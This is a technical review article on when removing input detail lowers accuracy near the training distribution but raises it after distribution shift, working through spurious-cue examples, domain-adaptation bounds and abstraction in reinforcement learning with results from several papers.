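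In one experiment in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, models classify coloured digits whose colour is an unstable cue, and one model receives the digits in grey. With 500 training images, the grey model reached 82.0% OOD accuracy, against 69.0% for ordinary training on the coloured digits. With 2,000 images, the grey model reached 93.0% and ordinary training reached 90.0%. The researchers call the grey model an oracle because it depends on knowing in advance that colour will mislead. Ordinary training doesn't use that knowledge, but its gap to the oracle narrowed from 13 points to 3 with four times as much data.

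## Why removing detail can lower accuracy nearby and raise it further away

In the coloured-digit experiment, the model with grey input did better after the shift because colour had predicted the label in training and then misled the models that received it. The general argument for abstract inputs has the same form and rests on four premises:

1. The detail helps to predict the answer on the training distribution.
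2. Part of the relation between the detail and the answer changes under the shift.
3. A model that receives the detail comes to rely on that part.
4. The abstraction removes that part and keeps what is stable.

If all four hold, removing the detail lowers accuracy close to the training distribution and raises it once the relation has changed enough. Any of them can fail, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

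### An example with two cues

Suppose a model has two cues to whether a tomato is ripe: its redness and the colour of the crate that the pickers put it in. Half of the tomatoes are ripe. Redness gives the right answer 80% of the time on any farm. Crate colour gives the right answer 90% of the time on the training farm and a fraction $q$ of the time elsewhere, because other pickers have other habits. Among ripe tomatoes, and likewise among unripe ones, the two cues err independently of each other. On the training farm, this gives four cases:

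| Redness | Crate colour | Share of tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72% |
| Wrong | Right | 18% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% |

When the cues agree, the best rule gives the answer they share. They disagree on 26% of the tomatoes, and the crate is right on 18 of those 26. The best rule therefore sides with the crate every time, so redness never changes its answer. The same result follows from the odds. If $y$ (the truth), $s$ (redness) and $u$ (crate colour) are each $+1$ for ripe and $-1$ for unripe, then

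$$\ln\frac{P(y=1\mid s,u)}{P(y=-1\mid s,u)}=s\ln 4+u\ln 9,$$

and $\ln 9\approx2.20$ outweighs $\ln 4\approx1.39$.

The rule that uses both cues scores 90% in training and $q$ after the shift. A rule that receives only redness scores 80% everywhere, so the two are equal at $q=0.8$. The rule that uses both cues is five points ahead at $q=0.85$, but 30 points behind at $q=0.5$ and 70 points behind at $q=0.1$. "Near" and "far" here mean a small or a large fall in the crate's reliability.

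The crate's colour lowers accuracy on the new farm only because the model applies the old farm's rule there. A model trained on the new farm could ignore the colour or, if $q$ were 0.1, reverse the rule and score 90%.

If the crate's colour is stable, so that $q$ is 0.9 on every farm, discarding it lowers accuracy by ten points everywhere, and the model without it never does better. Such losses add up when an abstraction drops several stable details. A majority vote of three independent cues that are each right 80% of the time is right 89.6% of the time, so keeping only one cue lowers accuracy by almost ten points on all data.

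Whether to discard a cue then depends on how likely its reliability is to fall, and how far. Suppose the crate's reliability will either stay at 90% or fall to 50%. Discarding the crate lowers accuracy by ten percentage points in the first case and raises it by 30 in the second, so it raises average accuracy if the chance of the fall is above one in four. If the reliability might fall only to 70%, the chance has to be above one in two.

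### Why models rely on unstable cues

In the tomato example, even a perfect learner relies on the crate, because redness predicts the label less reliably in training. But an object's shape often determines its label completely, in which case the best rule need not use the background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied why trained models use the background anyway.

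The researchers chose tasks that should be easy. The stable features determine the label and have the same distribution in all data. The unstable cue takes only two values in training, is a separate part of the input, and is independent of the stable features once the label is known. In one task, a linear classifier sorts handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9, and also receives a number that represents a background colour. The more often this number agreed with the label in training, the lower the accuracy was when the researchers reversed the relation for the test.

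One cause, which Nagarajan and colleagues call geometric skew, affects max-margin classifiers. Such a classifier uses the smallest weights (measured by length, $\|w\|$) that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In the digit data, fitting more examples required larger weights. They don't explain why, but they suspect that larger samples contain more hard cases.

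Suppose the background agrees with the label in most examples. The classifier could ignore it and fit every example with the stable features, which takes weights $w_{\text{all}}$. Alternatively, it could let the background handle the majority and use the stable features only for the few examples where the background is wrong, which takes much smaller weights $w_{\text{min}}$. The second solution is shorter overall, so the max-margin classifier moves towards it. If the background is $+1$ or $-1$, its weight $w_u$ satisfies

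$$1-2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\text{min}}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}}\ \le\ w_u\ \le\ \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\text{min}}\|}-1.$$

For example, if $w_{\text{min}}$ is 4% as long as $w_{\text{all}}$, then $w_u$ is at least 0.6. Reversing the background lowers the score of a majority example by $2w_u$, or at least 1.2, so every majority example that had a score of exactly 1 is then misclassified. When the background agrees with the label only half the time, the two lengths become similar and the upper limit falls towards zero.

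The other cause, statistical skew, comes from gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. It appears even in a data set with only four different inputs, where the stable cue and the background are each $+1$ or $-1$. The max-margin classifier ignores the background here, but gradient descent takes a very long time to reach it. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so the first steps move the weights towards the average of the label times the input. If the background matches the label with probability $p$, that average is $2p-1$ for the background, or 0.8 when $p$ is 0.9. Later steps reduce the background's influence, but they get smaller as the loss shrinks.

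Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the background's contribution to the output, relative to that of the stable features, falls only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time, with a constant of proportionality that grows with $p$. Halving this relative contribution requires squaring the training time, for instance from a thousand steps to a million.

To test whether this also happens in neural networks, they made two copies of each training image, one with a cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the geometry of the data, so any extra reliance on the cue had to come from how often it agreed with the label. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue.

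In these easy tasks, linear classifiers rely on the unstable cue only if the data have one of the two skews. This is good support for the premise that models come to rely on unstable detail, because the reliance can arise even when the stable features are strong. It also means that improving the stable features may not solve the problem, whereas removing the cue from the input leaves the model nothing unstable to use. The researchers stress that failures can have other causes in real data and deep networks.

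A person may also fail to notice that a detail is predictive. In another of their experiments, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs, most of which were tinted blue and some green. The tint was unrelated to the animal. When every test photograph was tinted green, accuracy fell by at least 20 points. The researchers attribute the fall to a correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels, which the eye can't see.

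### The same information as input and as a training target

The most direct test of the argument is to give a model extra information and measure its accuracy both in and out of distribution. *In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) did this on three tasks.

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model predicts the person's recorded gender. The extra information is seven attributes, such as whether the person has a beard, and the shifted photographs show people wearing hats. In the cropland task, the model decides whether a satellite image shows mostly cropland. The extra information is the location's coordinates and images in frequency bands that reveal vegetation. The training data come from Iowa, Missouri and Illinois, and the shifted data from Indiana and Kentucky. In the land-cover task, the model sorts satellite time series into six types of land, with climate data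 as the extra information. It trains on places outside Africa and is tested on Africa.

The researchers compared three models per task. The baseline doesn't use the extra information. The second receives it as input. The third never receives it as input. It first learns to predict the extra information from the ordinary input, using unlabelled examples from both distributions, and then learns the real task from labelled examples. The table gives ID and OOD accuracy in per cent, averaged over five trials.

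| Task | Baseline (ID / OOD) | Extra information as input (ID / OOD) | Extra information as pretraining target (ID / OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 90.5 / 72.6 | 92.4 / 77.4 | 94.0 / 77.7 |
| Cropland | 94.5 / 90.3 | 95.3 / 84.2 | 95.1 / 91.6 |
| Land cover | 75.9 / 58.3 | 76.6 / 54.8 | 72.5 / 61.0 |

Using the extra information as input raised average ID accuracy on all three tasks, which fits the premise that detail helps near the training distribution. It also lowered OOD accuracy on the two satellite tasks, by about 6 and 3.5 points. The cropland result is firmer because the 90% intervals for land cover overlap slightly.

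CelebA is the counter-example, since adding attributes to the pixels raised both ID and OOD accuracy. Xie and colleagues suggest that these attributes are robust to the shift. Across 100 different sets of attributes, ID and OOD accuracy correlated at 0.72, although adding a single attribute sometimes raised one and lowered the other. The attributes briefly describe what the photograph shows, so this result concerns adding an abstract description rather than finer detail.

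In a further cropland comparison, the model had the best ID accuracy, almost a point above the baseline, when it was given both coordinates and vegetation bands. With the vegetation bands alone, its ID accuracy was close to the baseline's, but its OOD accuracy was 1.5 points higher. The coordinates were the unstable detail: they helped the model interpolate between known fields but were no use in new states. Dropping both inputs to be safe would have lost the benefit of the vegetation bands.

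Detail can reduce OOD accuracy even when its true relation to the answer stays the same. In the linear model that Xie and colleagues analyse, a fixed formula relates the answer to the input and the extra information, but training estimates the weights with some error. Suppose one part of the extra information has no bearing on the answer, but noise in the training data gives it a weight of 0.1. If this part has a standard deviation of 1 in training, it adds 0.01 to the mean squared error. If its standard deviation grows to 20 after the shift, it adds 4. The argument therefore doesn't need to assume that the relation changes, because a small error in the learned relation can also reduce accuracy when the detail varies more.

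The pretraining results are less direct evidence about the form of the input, because the pretrained model learned from unlabelled examples of the shifted data and the baseline did not. On land cover, with smaller pretraining sets of equal size, OOD accuracy was 57.7% when the unlabelled examples came only from the training distribution and 59.8% when they came from both the training and shifted distributions.

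The method that gives *In-N-Out* its name combines the two uses. The model that receives the extra information labels a large number of unlabelled ID examples, and a model pretrained to predict that information then learns from these labels. The final model doesn't need the extra information at test time. It reached 95.5% ID and 91.9% OOD accuracy on cropland, and 77.4% and 61.5% on land cover, all higher than the baseline. So an unstable detail that is harmful as input can still be useful in training, and improving robustness doesn't always reduce ID accuracy.

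### Knowing what to discard

The argument assumes that the designer knows which detail is unstable, but the designer cannot learn this from training data drawn from one distribution. In the tomato example, the training farm's data are identical whether the crate's reliability later stays at 90% or falls to 10%, so no analysis of those data can show which will happen.

Unlabelled data from the new farm can show that a cue has become less reliable, but not which one. On the training farm, redness and crate colour agree on 74% of tomatoes. If they agree on only half of the tomatoes on the new farm, the reliability of either cue could have fallen to 50%. Someone who assumed it was crate colour and relied on redness alone would do no better than chance if redness were the cue that had changed.

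The knowledge has to come from labelled data in several environments or from understanding the process, for example knowing that pickers choose crates by habit. The cropland task was an easy case for coordinates, because new states obviously have new ones. Xie and colleagues leave open how to automatically divide information into what the model should receive and what it should only learn to predict.

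### When removing an unstable feature hurts

Removing a feature doesn't always help, even when the feature really is unstable. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this with a single training example. The true answer is $y=2z_1+2z_2$, and the unstable feature is $s=z_1+\alpha z_2$. The example has $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, so $s=1$ and $y=2$. Removing $s$ takes away no information, since it can be computed from $z_1$ and $z_2$.

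Many sets of weights fit this one example, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without $s$, it puts a weight of 2 on $z_1$ and 0 on $z_2$, for a sum of squares of 4. With $s$, it puts a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$, for a sum of 2. As $s$ contains $\alpha z_2$, the second model in effect gives $z_2$ a weight of $\alpha$. The correct weight is 2. When $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 4, including $s$ brings the weight on $z_2$ closer to 2, even though the training data didn't cover that direction, so removing $s$ increases the error on new data. When $\alpha$ lies outside that range, removing $s$ reduces the error.

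Khani and Liang generalise this to any number of features. The effect of removing a feature depends on whether the feature and the answer are related in the same way in the directions that training covered and in those it did not, weighted by how much the test data vary in the uncovered directions. Removing the feature can raise or lower the error even if the feature and the answer are independent in both training and test data, so knowing only how the two are related is not enough to predict the effect.

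Their experiments with neural networks fit both this objection and the argument for abstraction. In one, the task is to name the left of two handwritten digits shown side by side. The unstable feature is the label of the right-hand digit, which matches the left one about 90% of the time. With only 1,000 labelled examples, removing that label lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.8% on matching pairs but rose from 53.4% to 64.1% on non-matching pairs. If these two rates stay fixed while the share of matching pairs changes, the models with and without the label are equally accurate when about 86% of pairs match, which is only about four points below the share in the training data.

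The averages can hide much larger effects on particular groups. When the task was to predict whether a celebrity wears lipstick, removing information about earrings lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings but no lipstick, and fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both.

Removing one unstable feature can also make a model depend more on another. When the researchers removed hair colour from the lipstick task but left the earrings in, accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. A model given an abstraction that discards only some misleading details may therefore do worse than one given the raw input on shifts that involve the remaining ones.

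Removing a feature lowers accuracy partly because training data is limited. In the two-digit task, the gap between the models narrowed as the training set grew, because the larger set covered more of the possible variation. Unlabelled data can also help. Khani and Liang used the model with the extra feature to label 50,000 unlabelled pairs, then trained a model without the feature on those labels. The second model matched the first's overall accuracy of 92.7%, but its accuracy on non-matching pairs was only 56.7%, so it kept less than a third of the gain from removal. On the lipstick task, the same method recovered most of the lost overall accuracy and kept almost all of the gain for people with earrings but no lipstick.

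Some losses also occur because the removed detail helps determine the answer. In a task on toxic comments, removing identity words such as "gay" lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%, and unlabelled data recovered only part of the loss. The researchers note that some comments are toxic about one group but not about another, so whether they are toxic depends partly on the identity word.

### Matching features across distributions

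If designers can't say which details are unstable, they might look for a description that makes training data and shifted data look alike. A result from Ben-David and colleagues in 2007 encourages this idea. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it as follows. For $n$ examples from each distribution and any rule $h$ in a set $\mathcal H$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

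$$\epsilon_T(h)\le\hat\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+\lambda^*+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\log n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

In this bound, $\epsilon_T(h)$ is the error on the shifted distribution and $\hat\epsilon_S(h)$ is the error on the training sample. The term $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in $\mathcal H$, between how often the two rules disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on shifted inputs. The term $\lambda^*$ is the smallest sum of errors on the two distributions that any single rule in $\mathcal H$ can reach. The last term shrinks with more data, and the $d$ in it is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of rules is.

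A map that makes the two sets of inputs look alike reduces $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$, and training keeps $\hat\epsilon_S$ low. But the map can increase $\lambda^*$, which nobody can measure without labels from the shifted distribution.

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which this rules out accuracy on both training and shifted inputs. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. Shifted inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. The rule "1 if the input lies between −½ and 1½" is perfect on both. A map then adds 1 to inputs up to zero and subtracts 1 from positive ones. Both sets are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match. But the map has merged inputs with different labels. The upper half has label 1 in training and 0 after the shift, and the lower half has the reverse. Any rule on the mapped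 inputs is therefore wrong about each point in exactly one of the two distributions, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the error that applies to any map $g$ and any rule $h$ on its output when the labels are binary. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{\text{JS}}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the label frequencies differ by at least as much as the mapped inputs, then

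$$\epsilon_S(h\circ g)+\epsilon_T(h\circ g)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Big(d_{\text{JS}}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{\text{JS}}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2,$$

where $Y$ stands for the labels and $Z$ for the mapped inputs, in training ($S$) and after the shift ($T$).

The hot week raises the share of ripe tomatoes from 50% to 80%. If the mapped inputs have the same distribution in both weeks, the formula gives a total error of at least 3.7 percentage points, but the real minimum is much higher. The model must label the same share of tomatoes ripe in both weeks, so if it is perfect in the ordinary week, it labels 50% ripe in the hot week and gets at least 30% wrong. The formula's limit is loose, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, but it shows that when the frequency of the answers changes, the distribution of a good description has to change too.

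The predicted harm appeared in experiments on three sets of digit images with different label frequencies. A network learned features that a second network could not use to tell which set an image came from. In four transfers between sets, accuracy on the new set rose within ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the training set kept rising. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes more generally that when label frequencies differ, aligning the features more closely raises the minimum combined error.

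A description may therefore look stable across two distributions only because it leaves out the information that the answer has changed.

### Whether only the true mechanism generalises

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim than the four-premise argument. They propose that a system generalises outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses there is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This means that the representation's parts and operations correspond to those of the process and preserve its relations on every admissible input. A formula for $x^2$ meets this condition, but a network that has learned to approximate $x^2$ between −3 and 3 does not.

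Their clearest evidence comes from ReLU networks, which compute functions made of straight pieces and continue the last piece beyond the training range. If such a network learned $x^2$ up to 3, it predicts about 27 at $x=6$, where the correct value is 36. But a ReLU network that learns $|x|$ from a range containing the corner can extrapolate almost perfectly, because $|x|$ consists of two straight pieces. This contrast supports the view that the failure comes from a mismatch between model and process, rather than from distance alone.

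The claim is too strong as a general condition for generalisation. The redness rule is right 80% of the time on every farm, yet it doesn't resemble the process that ripens tomatoes. The baseline network in the cropland task, also a fitted model, scored 90.3% in two states it had no data from. Rocha and colleagues anticipate this objection by saying that their criterion concerns exactness rather than accuracy, and they call it a criterion rather than a theorem. They also accept that one fitted system, GraIL, generalises to new entities without being exact. But then a designer, who usually has to choose between inexact models, can't use the criterion to predict which will do better.

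The paper lists results that would refute its claims. One is a fitted system that can't represent a process exactly but still agrees with it exactly, without getting worse, on shifts chosen by an adversary. Partial success wouldn't count, so this test is very hard for any fitted model to pass. A more attainable result is evidence that out-of-distribution generalisation on such processes keeps improving with more data or larger models, at a rate that does not approach zero.

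Finding the right structure also takes prior knowledge. In one of their experiments, a search over formulas recovered $\sin(x^2+y^2)$ from data in a limited region and extrapolated correctly. When the researchers removed sine from the allowed operations, the search returned a wrong formula. They argue that people built in most of the exactness in present systems.

The paper's most useful rule for choosing inputs is that a prediction inherits the limits of every fitted component it passes through. The researchers tested this on a quantity that depends only on the distance from a centre. Models that computed this distance exactly and discarded the angle had an error of 0.049 on familiar data and 0.046 at new angles. At new distances, their error was 4.88, about twice the 2.42 of ordinary networks that received the full coordinates. Discarding the angle protected the models from changes in angle,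 but they still had to extrapolate a fitted curve when the distance changed.

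## How coarse an input should be

Detail can lower accuracy on shifted data even when every cue stays as reliable as it was in training. With finer descriptions, fewer training examples share each one, and more new examples have a description that never occurred in training. Suppose the tomato sorter is a lookup table that stores the usual answer for each description. If the descriptions are red, orange and green, 1,000 training photographs give each entry plenty of examples. If the description is the exact pair of average red and green values, each from 0 to 255, the table has 65,536 entries, and at least 98% of them are empty. In slightly different light, the table will have no answer for many tomatoes because they fall on empty entries, even though nothing about ripeness has changed.

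A coarser input can help when an unstable cue gives the model a wrong answer or an unfamiliar description gives it no answer. But an input that is too coarse lacks information the model needs.

### Approximation and estimation error

Let $h^*$ be the best possible rule on raw inputs, $g^*$ the best rule on the descriptions $\varphi(x)$, and $\hat g$ the rule that training actually finds. The error of the learned rule, compared with the best possible one, has two parts:

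$$\epsilon(\hat g)-\epsilon(h^*)=\underbrace{\epsilon(g^*)-\epsilon(h^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{\epsilon(\hat g)-\epsilon(g^*)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

Approximation error arises because the description cannot express the best answer. When the farm grew two varieties of tomato, describing them by colour alone gave an approximation error of ten percentage points. More data doesn't reduce this error, but a finer description can, and never increases it.

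Estimation error arises when there is too little training data to learn the answer for every description. It usually grows as the descriptions get finer, because the same examples have to cover more of them.

### Agents that act on their history

Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this trade-off under distribution shift. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected total reward

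$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the agent can't observe everything about its situation, it may need its history, which is the sequence of its observations and actions so far.

Their main example is the children's game of hot and cold. The agent moves up, down, left or right on an infinite grid to find a goal. It doesn't know its position, and after each move it learns only whether it got closer ("warm") or farther away ("cold"). Each step has eight possible combinations of move and hint, so there are up to $8^t$ histories of $t$ steps. No finite amount of training can cover histories of every length.

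An abstraction map $\varphi$ assigns every history to one of $n$ abstract states, and the agent chooses its action using only the abstract state. In the hot-and-cold game, eight abstract states (the four directions of the grid and the four diagonals) are enough for nearly optimal play. They work equally well whether the goal is 3 or 50 steps away.

The shift is a change in where the agent starts. The rules of the game stay the same, but the starting positions in training and testing need not overlap. "Near" and "far" can then be defined by the number of steps from the start to the goal.

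### The bound on performance after the shift

The abstract states form a small task of their own, with an average reward for each state and action and an average probability of moving to each other state. The agent finds the best policy $\pi^\varphi$ for the abstract version of the training task and then uses it in the test. Mustakim and Lehnert's Theorem 1 limits how much worse this policy can be than the best policy $\pi^*$ for the test:

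$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^\varphi)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{d}\Big(\underbrace{\|\varepsilon_r^{\varphi}\|_d+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\|\varepsilon_p^{\varphi}\|_d}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{\|\varepsilon_r^{\text{OOD}}\|_d+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\|\varepsilon_p^{\text{OOD}}\|_d}_{\text{OOD estimation error}}\Big).$$

The terms $\varepsilon_r^{\varphi}$ and $\varepsilon_p^{\varphi}$ are the differences in rewards and transition probabilities between the real test task and its abstract version. $\varepsilon_r^{\text{OOD}}$ and $\varepsilon_p^{\text{OOD}}$ are the same differences between the abstract training task and the abstract test task. $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible total reward. The subscript $d$ means that each difference is weighted by how often the agent encounters it, and the sum adds the result when the agent follows $\pi^*$ to the result when it follows $\pi^\varphi$.

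Weighting errors by visits allows much coarser maps than a worst-case limit would. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor of 100 positions to a reward at the end, and the map has only two abstract states, "at the reward" and "anywhere else". On average, the next step from "anywhere else" reaches the reward one time in 100. If the map uses this average, the error in the transition probabilities is 1.98 out of a possible 2 for the last position, but only 0.02 for each of the other 99. Ignoring discounting, the average error over the walk is 0.04. Mustakim and Lehnert point out the drawback that the weighting depends on the policy. For an agent that always walks away from the reward, a map with a single abstract state would have no error. The theorem therefore requires small errors under the visits of both policies.

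The bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards of at most 1, the highest possible discounted return is 10. If the abstract training and test tasks differ only in where 5% of the transition probability goes, the bound allows a loss of 9. The bound is more useful for listing what can go wrong than for predicting performance.

Mustakim and Lehnert distinguish four sources of error:

1. The map merges histories that call for different actions, so no policy on the abstract states is optimal.
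2. Training is too short for the agent to learn enough about every abstract state.
3. The test takes the agent to abstract states that it rarely or never visited in training.
4. The same abstract state leads to different rewards or different next states in the test than in training.

When an abstract state starts to lead to different outcomes, the problem resembles that of unstable cues. A separate problem is that the agent may meet abstract states it never visited in training, even if it learned the training task perfectly. Adding abstract states reduces the harm from merging different inputs, but it spreads the training over more states and can make unvisited ones more common.

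### The U-shaped curve

To turn this into a formula for the number of abstract states, Mustakim and Lehnert add two assumptions. One is that the agent learns the rewards and transitions of every abstract state it visits to within a small error $\varepsilon$, and knows nothing about the others. The other is that the visit frequencies in training and in the test are two separate draws from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes every way of dividing the visits among the $n$ states equally likely. Their Corollary 1 then limits the loss to the order of

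$$\frac{1}{n^{|\mathcal A|}}+(1-u)\,\varepsilon+u+B,\qquad u=\frac{n-1}{T+n-1},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $T$ is the number of training steps, and $B$ limits the error from abstract states that behave differently in the test.

The quantity $u$ is the expected share of test visits that go to states unseen in training. Under the flat prior, the training frequency $p$ of any one state has density $(n-1)(1-p)^{n-2}$, and the agent never visits that state in $T$ steps with probability $(1-p)^T$. Multiplying the two and integrating over $p$ gives $u$. With 1,000 training steps, $u$ is 0.9% for 10 abstract states, 9% for 100 and 50% for 1,000. As $n$ grows, the first term of the bound falls and $u$ rises, so the curve is U-shaped.

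The proof of the falling side has a gap. The corollary gives a rate of $n^{-|\mathcal A|}$, but the lemma behind it gives $n^{-1/|\mathcal A|}$ for rewards, which shrinks much more slowly. For transitions, the lemma gives $n^{-1/(n|\mathcal A|)}$, which approaches 1 as states are added instead of shrinking. With four actions, 1,000 training steps, all constants set to 1, and $\varepsilon$ and $B$ set to zero, the lowest point of the curve is at 5 abstract states under the corollary's rate and at almost 100 under the lemma's rate for rewards. A finer map still can't make the best available policy worse, but a designer can't use the formula to choose the number of states.

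The formula for the rising side depends entirely on the flat prior. Under this prior, the test visits are unrelated to the training visits, whereas a mild shift leaves most visits unchanged. The prior is also the same for all abstract states, so the formula depends on how many there are but not on which histories they merge. Finally, $B$ is written as a constant, although it depends on the map. Merging histories can change what an abstract state leads to after a shift, just as merging the two tomato varieties changed what yellow meant.

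The corollary is also an upper limit on the loss, so it can't prove Mustakim and Lehnert's suggestion that generalisation requires few abstract states. An agent that can judge an unfamiliar state by its similarity to familiar ones might generalise well with many.

### How the amount of data changes the comparison

The flat prior is still useful for showing how the amount of data and the shift interact. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question from either a coarse input with 100 possible descriptions or a fine one with 10,000. The best rule is right 95% of the time on the coarse input and 99% of the time on the fine one. The model learns the best answer for every description it has seen and guesses on the rest. If the test examples come from the training distribution itself, the expected unseen share is lower than $u$, because the model is most likely to have missed the rare descriptions.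 It is $n(n-1)/\big((T+n-1)(T+n)\big)$, where $T$ is now the number of training examples. The expected accuracies are:

| Training examples | Test distribution | Coarse input | Fine input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Same as training | 94.6% | 58.5% |
| 1,000 | Unrelated to training | 90.9% | 54.5% |
| 100,000 | Same as training | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| 100,000 | Unrelated to training | 95.0% | 94.5% |
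| 10,000,000 | Same as training | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| 10,000,000 | Unrelated to training | 95.0% | 99.0% |

The coarse input does better on both distributions with 1,000 examples, and the fine input does better on both with ten million. Detail helps on the training distribution and hurts after the shift only with 100,000 examples. So if unfamiliar descriptions are the only problem, the claim that detail helps near the training distribution and hurts far from it holds only for intermediate amounts of data.

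More training removes the problem here because every description has some chance of occurring in training under the prior. Many real shifts introduce descriptions that had no chance of occurring in training, so more data of the same kind doesn't help.

### Training three steps from the goal

Mustakim and Lehnert's experiment with the hot-and-cold game is a case of this kind, and it doesn't use the flat prior. The agent's input was the last $k$ steps of its history, each consisting of a move and a hint. For training, the researchers went through every starting position within three steps of the goal and every sequence of moves up to a fixed length. They recorded in a table how often each move was best for each $k$-step history. In the test, the agent looked up its last $k$ steps and chose each move with probability proportional to its count. If the history was not in the table, it chose any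 of the four moves with equal probability.

When the goal was 50 steps away, the agent made the fewest suboptimal moves with an input about four steps long. It did much worse with one or two steps. One warm move upwards shows that the goal is higher up, but not whether it is to the left or right.

Performance got worse again when histories were longer than four steps. The additional mistakes came from histories that were missing from the table. When the agent found its history in the table, it still made few mistakes, even with long histories. An agent that starts three steps from the goal can't make ten warm moves in a row unless it first wanders off, but one that starts 50 steps away can. A long history therefore reveals roughly how far away the agent is, which it doesn't need to know.

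The same long inputs caused no trouble when the test used the training positions. The number of suboptimal moves fell to about two, which is close to the minimum because the agent needs about two moves to orient itself. The detail did harm only far from the training distribution, even though the rules of the game and the meaning of the hints had not changed. Repeating the training would have added nothing, because the table already contained every history that could occur within the chosen length.

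With a suitable input, the agent made more suboptimal moves when it started farther from the goal, but the number did not grow as a share of the distance.

How much the long inputs hurt depends on what the agent does when it has no match for a history. Choosing at random is the worst reasonable option. If the agent instead dropped the oldest steps until it found a match, it should do about as well with long inputs as with short ones. The experiment therefore shows only that detail harms a learner that can't relate new histories to old ones.

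Neural networks do relate new inputs to old ones, but long histories seem to cause them trouble too. *BPP* (2026), on robots that learn from human demonstrations, gives the same explanation, that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so demonstrations can't cover them. It uses a vision-language model to pick out a few key frames and gives the policy only those. *Workspace Models* (2026) found that policies with the full history succeeded less often as tasks required longer memories, and that more demonstrations seemed to stop helping. It also attributes the decline to unstable cues, because irrelevant parts of a history can happen to predict the demonstrator's next action. The decline may therefore have both causes.

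### A sign that appears only once

Mustakim and Lehnert's other task shows that the information a map keeps matters more than how many abstract states it has. The agent starts on one side of a corridor with a reward in the middle. It sees a sign that points left or right towards the reward, then sees nothing else. Positions A (left) and B (right) are close to the reward, and C (left) and D (right) are farther out.

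Three abstract states are enough: "the sign pointed left", "the sign pointed right" and "at the reward". After training from A and B equally often, an agent with this map went straight to the reward from C and D at any distance. An agent that looked up its full history soon did no better than moving at random, because it had never seen histories of five or ten steps.

The last four steps were the best input in the hot-and-cold game, but they would be a poor choice here because they no longer include the sign after a few moves. Conversely, an agent in the hot-and-cold game that remembered only its first observation would have at most one hint. A designer therefore has to know which part of the history the task depends on.

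No map helps if the training set is wrong. An agent that trains from A and C sees only signs that point right. When it is tested from B and D, a map that separates the two signs leaves it with no experience of the left-pointing sign, and a map that merges them makes it go right, away from the reward. With the merged map, the agent fails even from B, which is close to the reward. The flat prior averages over good and bad training sets, so the corollary gives the same result for this training set as for the one that works.

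### Choosing an abstraction from limited data

François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017) had earlier studied the same trade-off without any shift in *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*. Their agents learn from a fixed set of recorded histories. An agent with $|\mathcal A|$ actions and $n$ descriptions has $|\mathcal A|^n$ possible deterministic policies. With four actions, as in the hot-and-cold game, there are 65,536 policies for the 8 one-step histories and about $3.4\times10^{38}$ for the 64 two-step ones. With more policies, a bad one is more likely to look good on the recorded data by chance.

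There is also a limit on the loss that remains with unlimited data. Suppose the agent's beliefs about its true situation, given the short description, differ from those it would have with the full history by at most $\epsilon$ (summed over all possible situations). The loss is then at most $2\epsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^3$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward in one step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Forgetting part of the history therefore causes none of this loss if that part would not change the agent's beliefs about its present situation.

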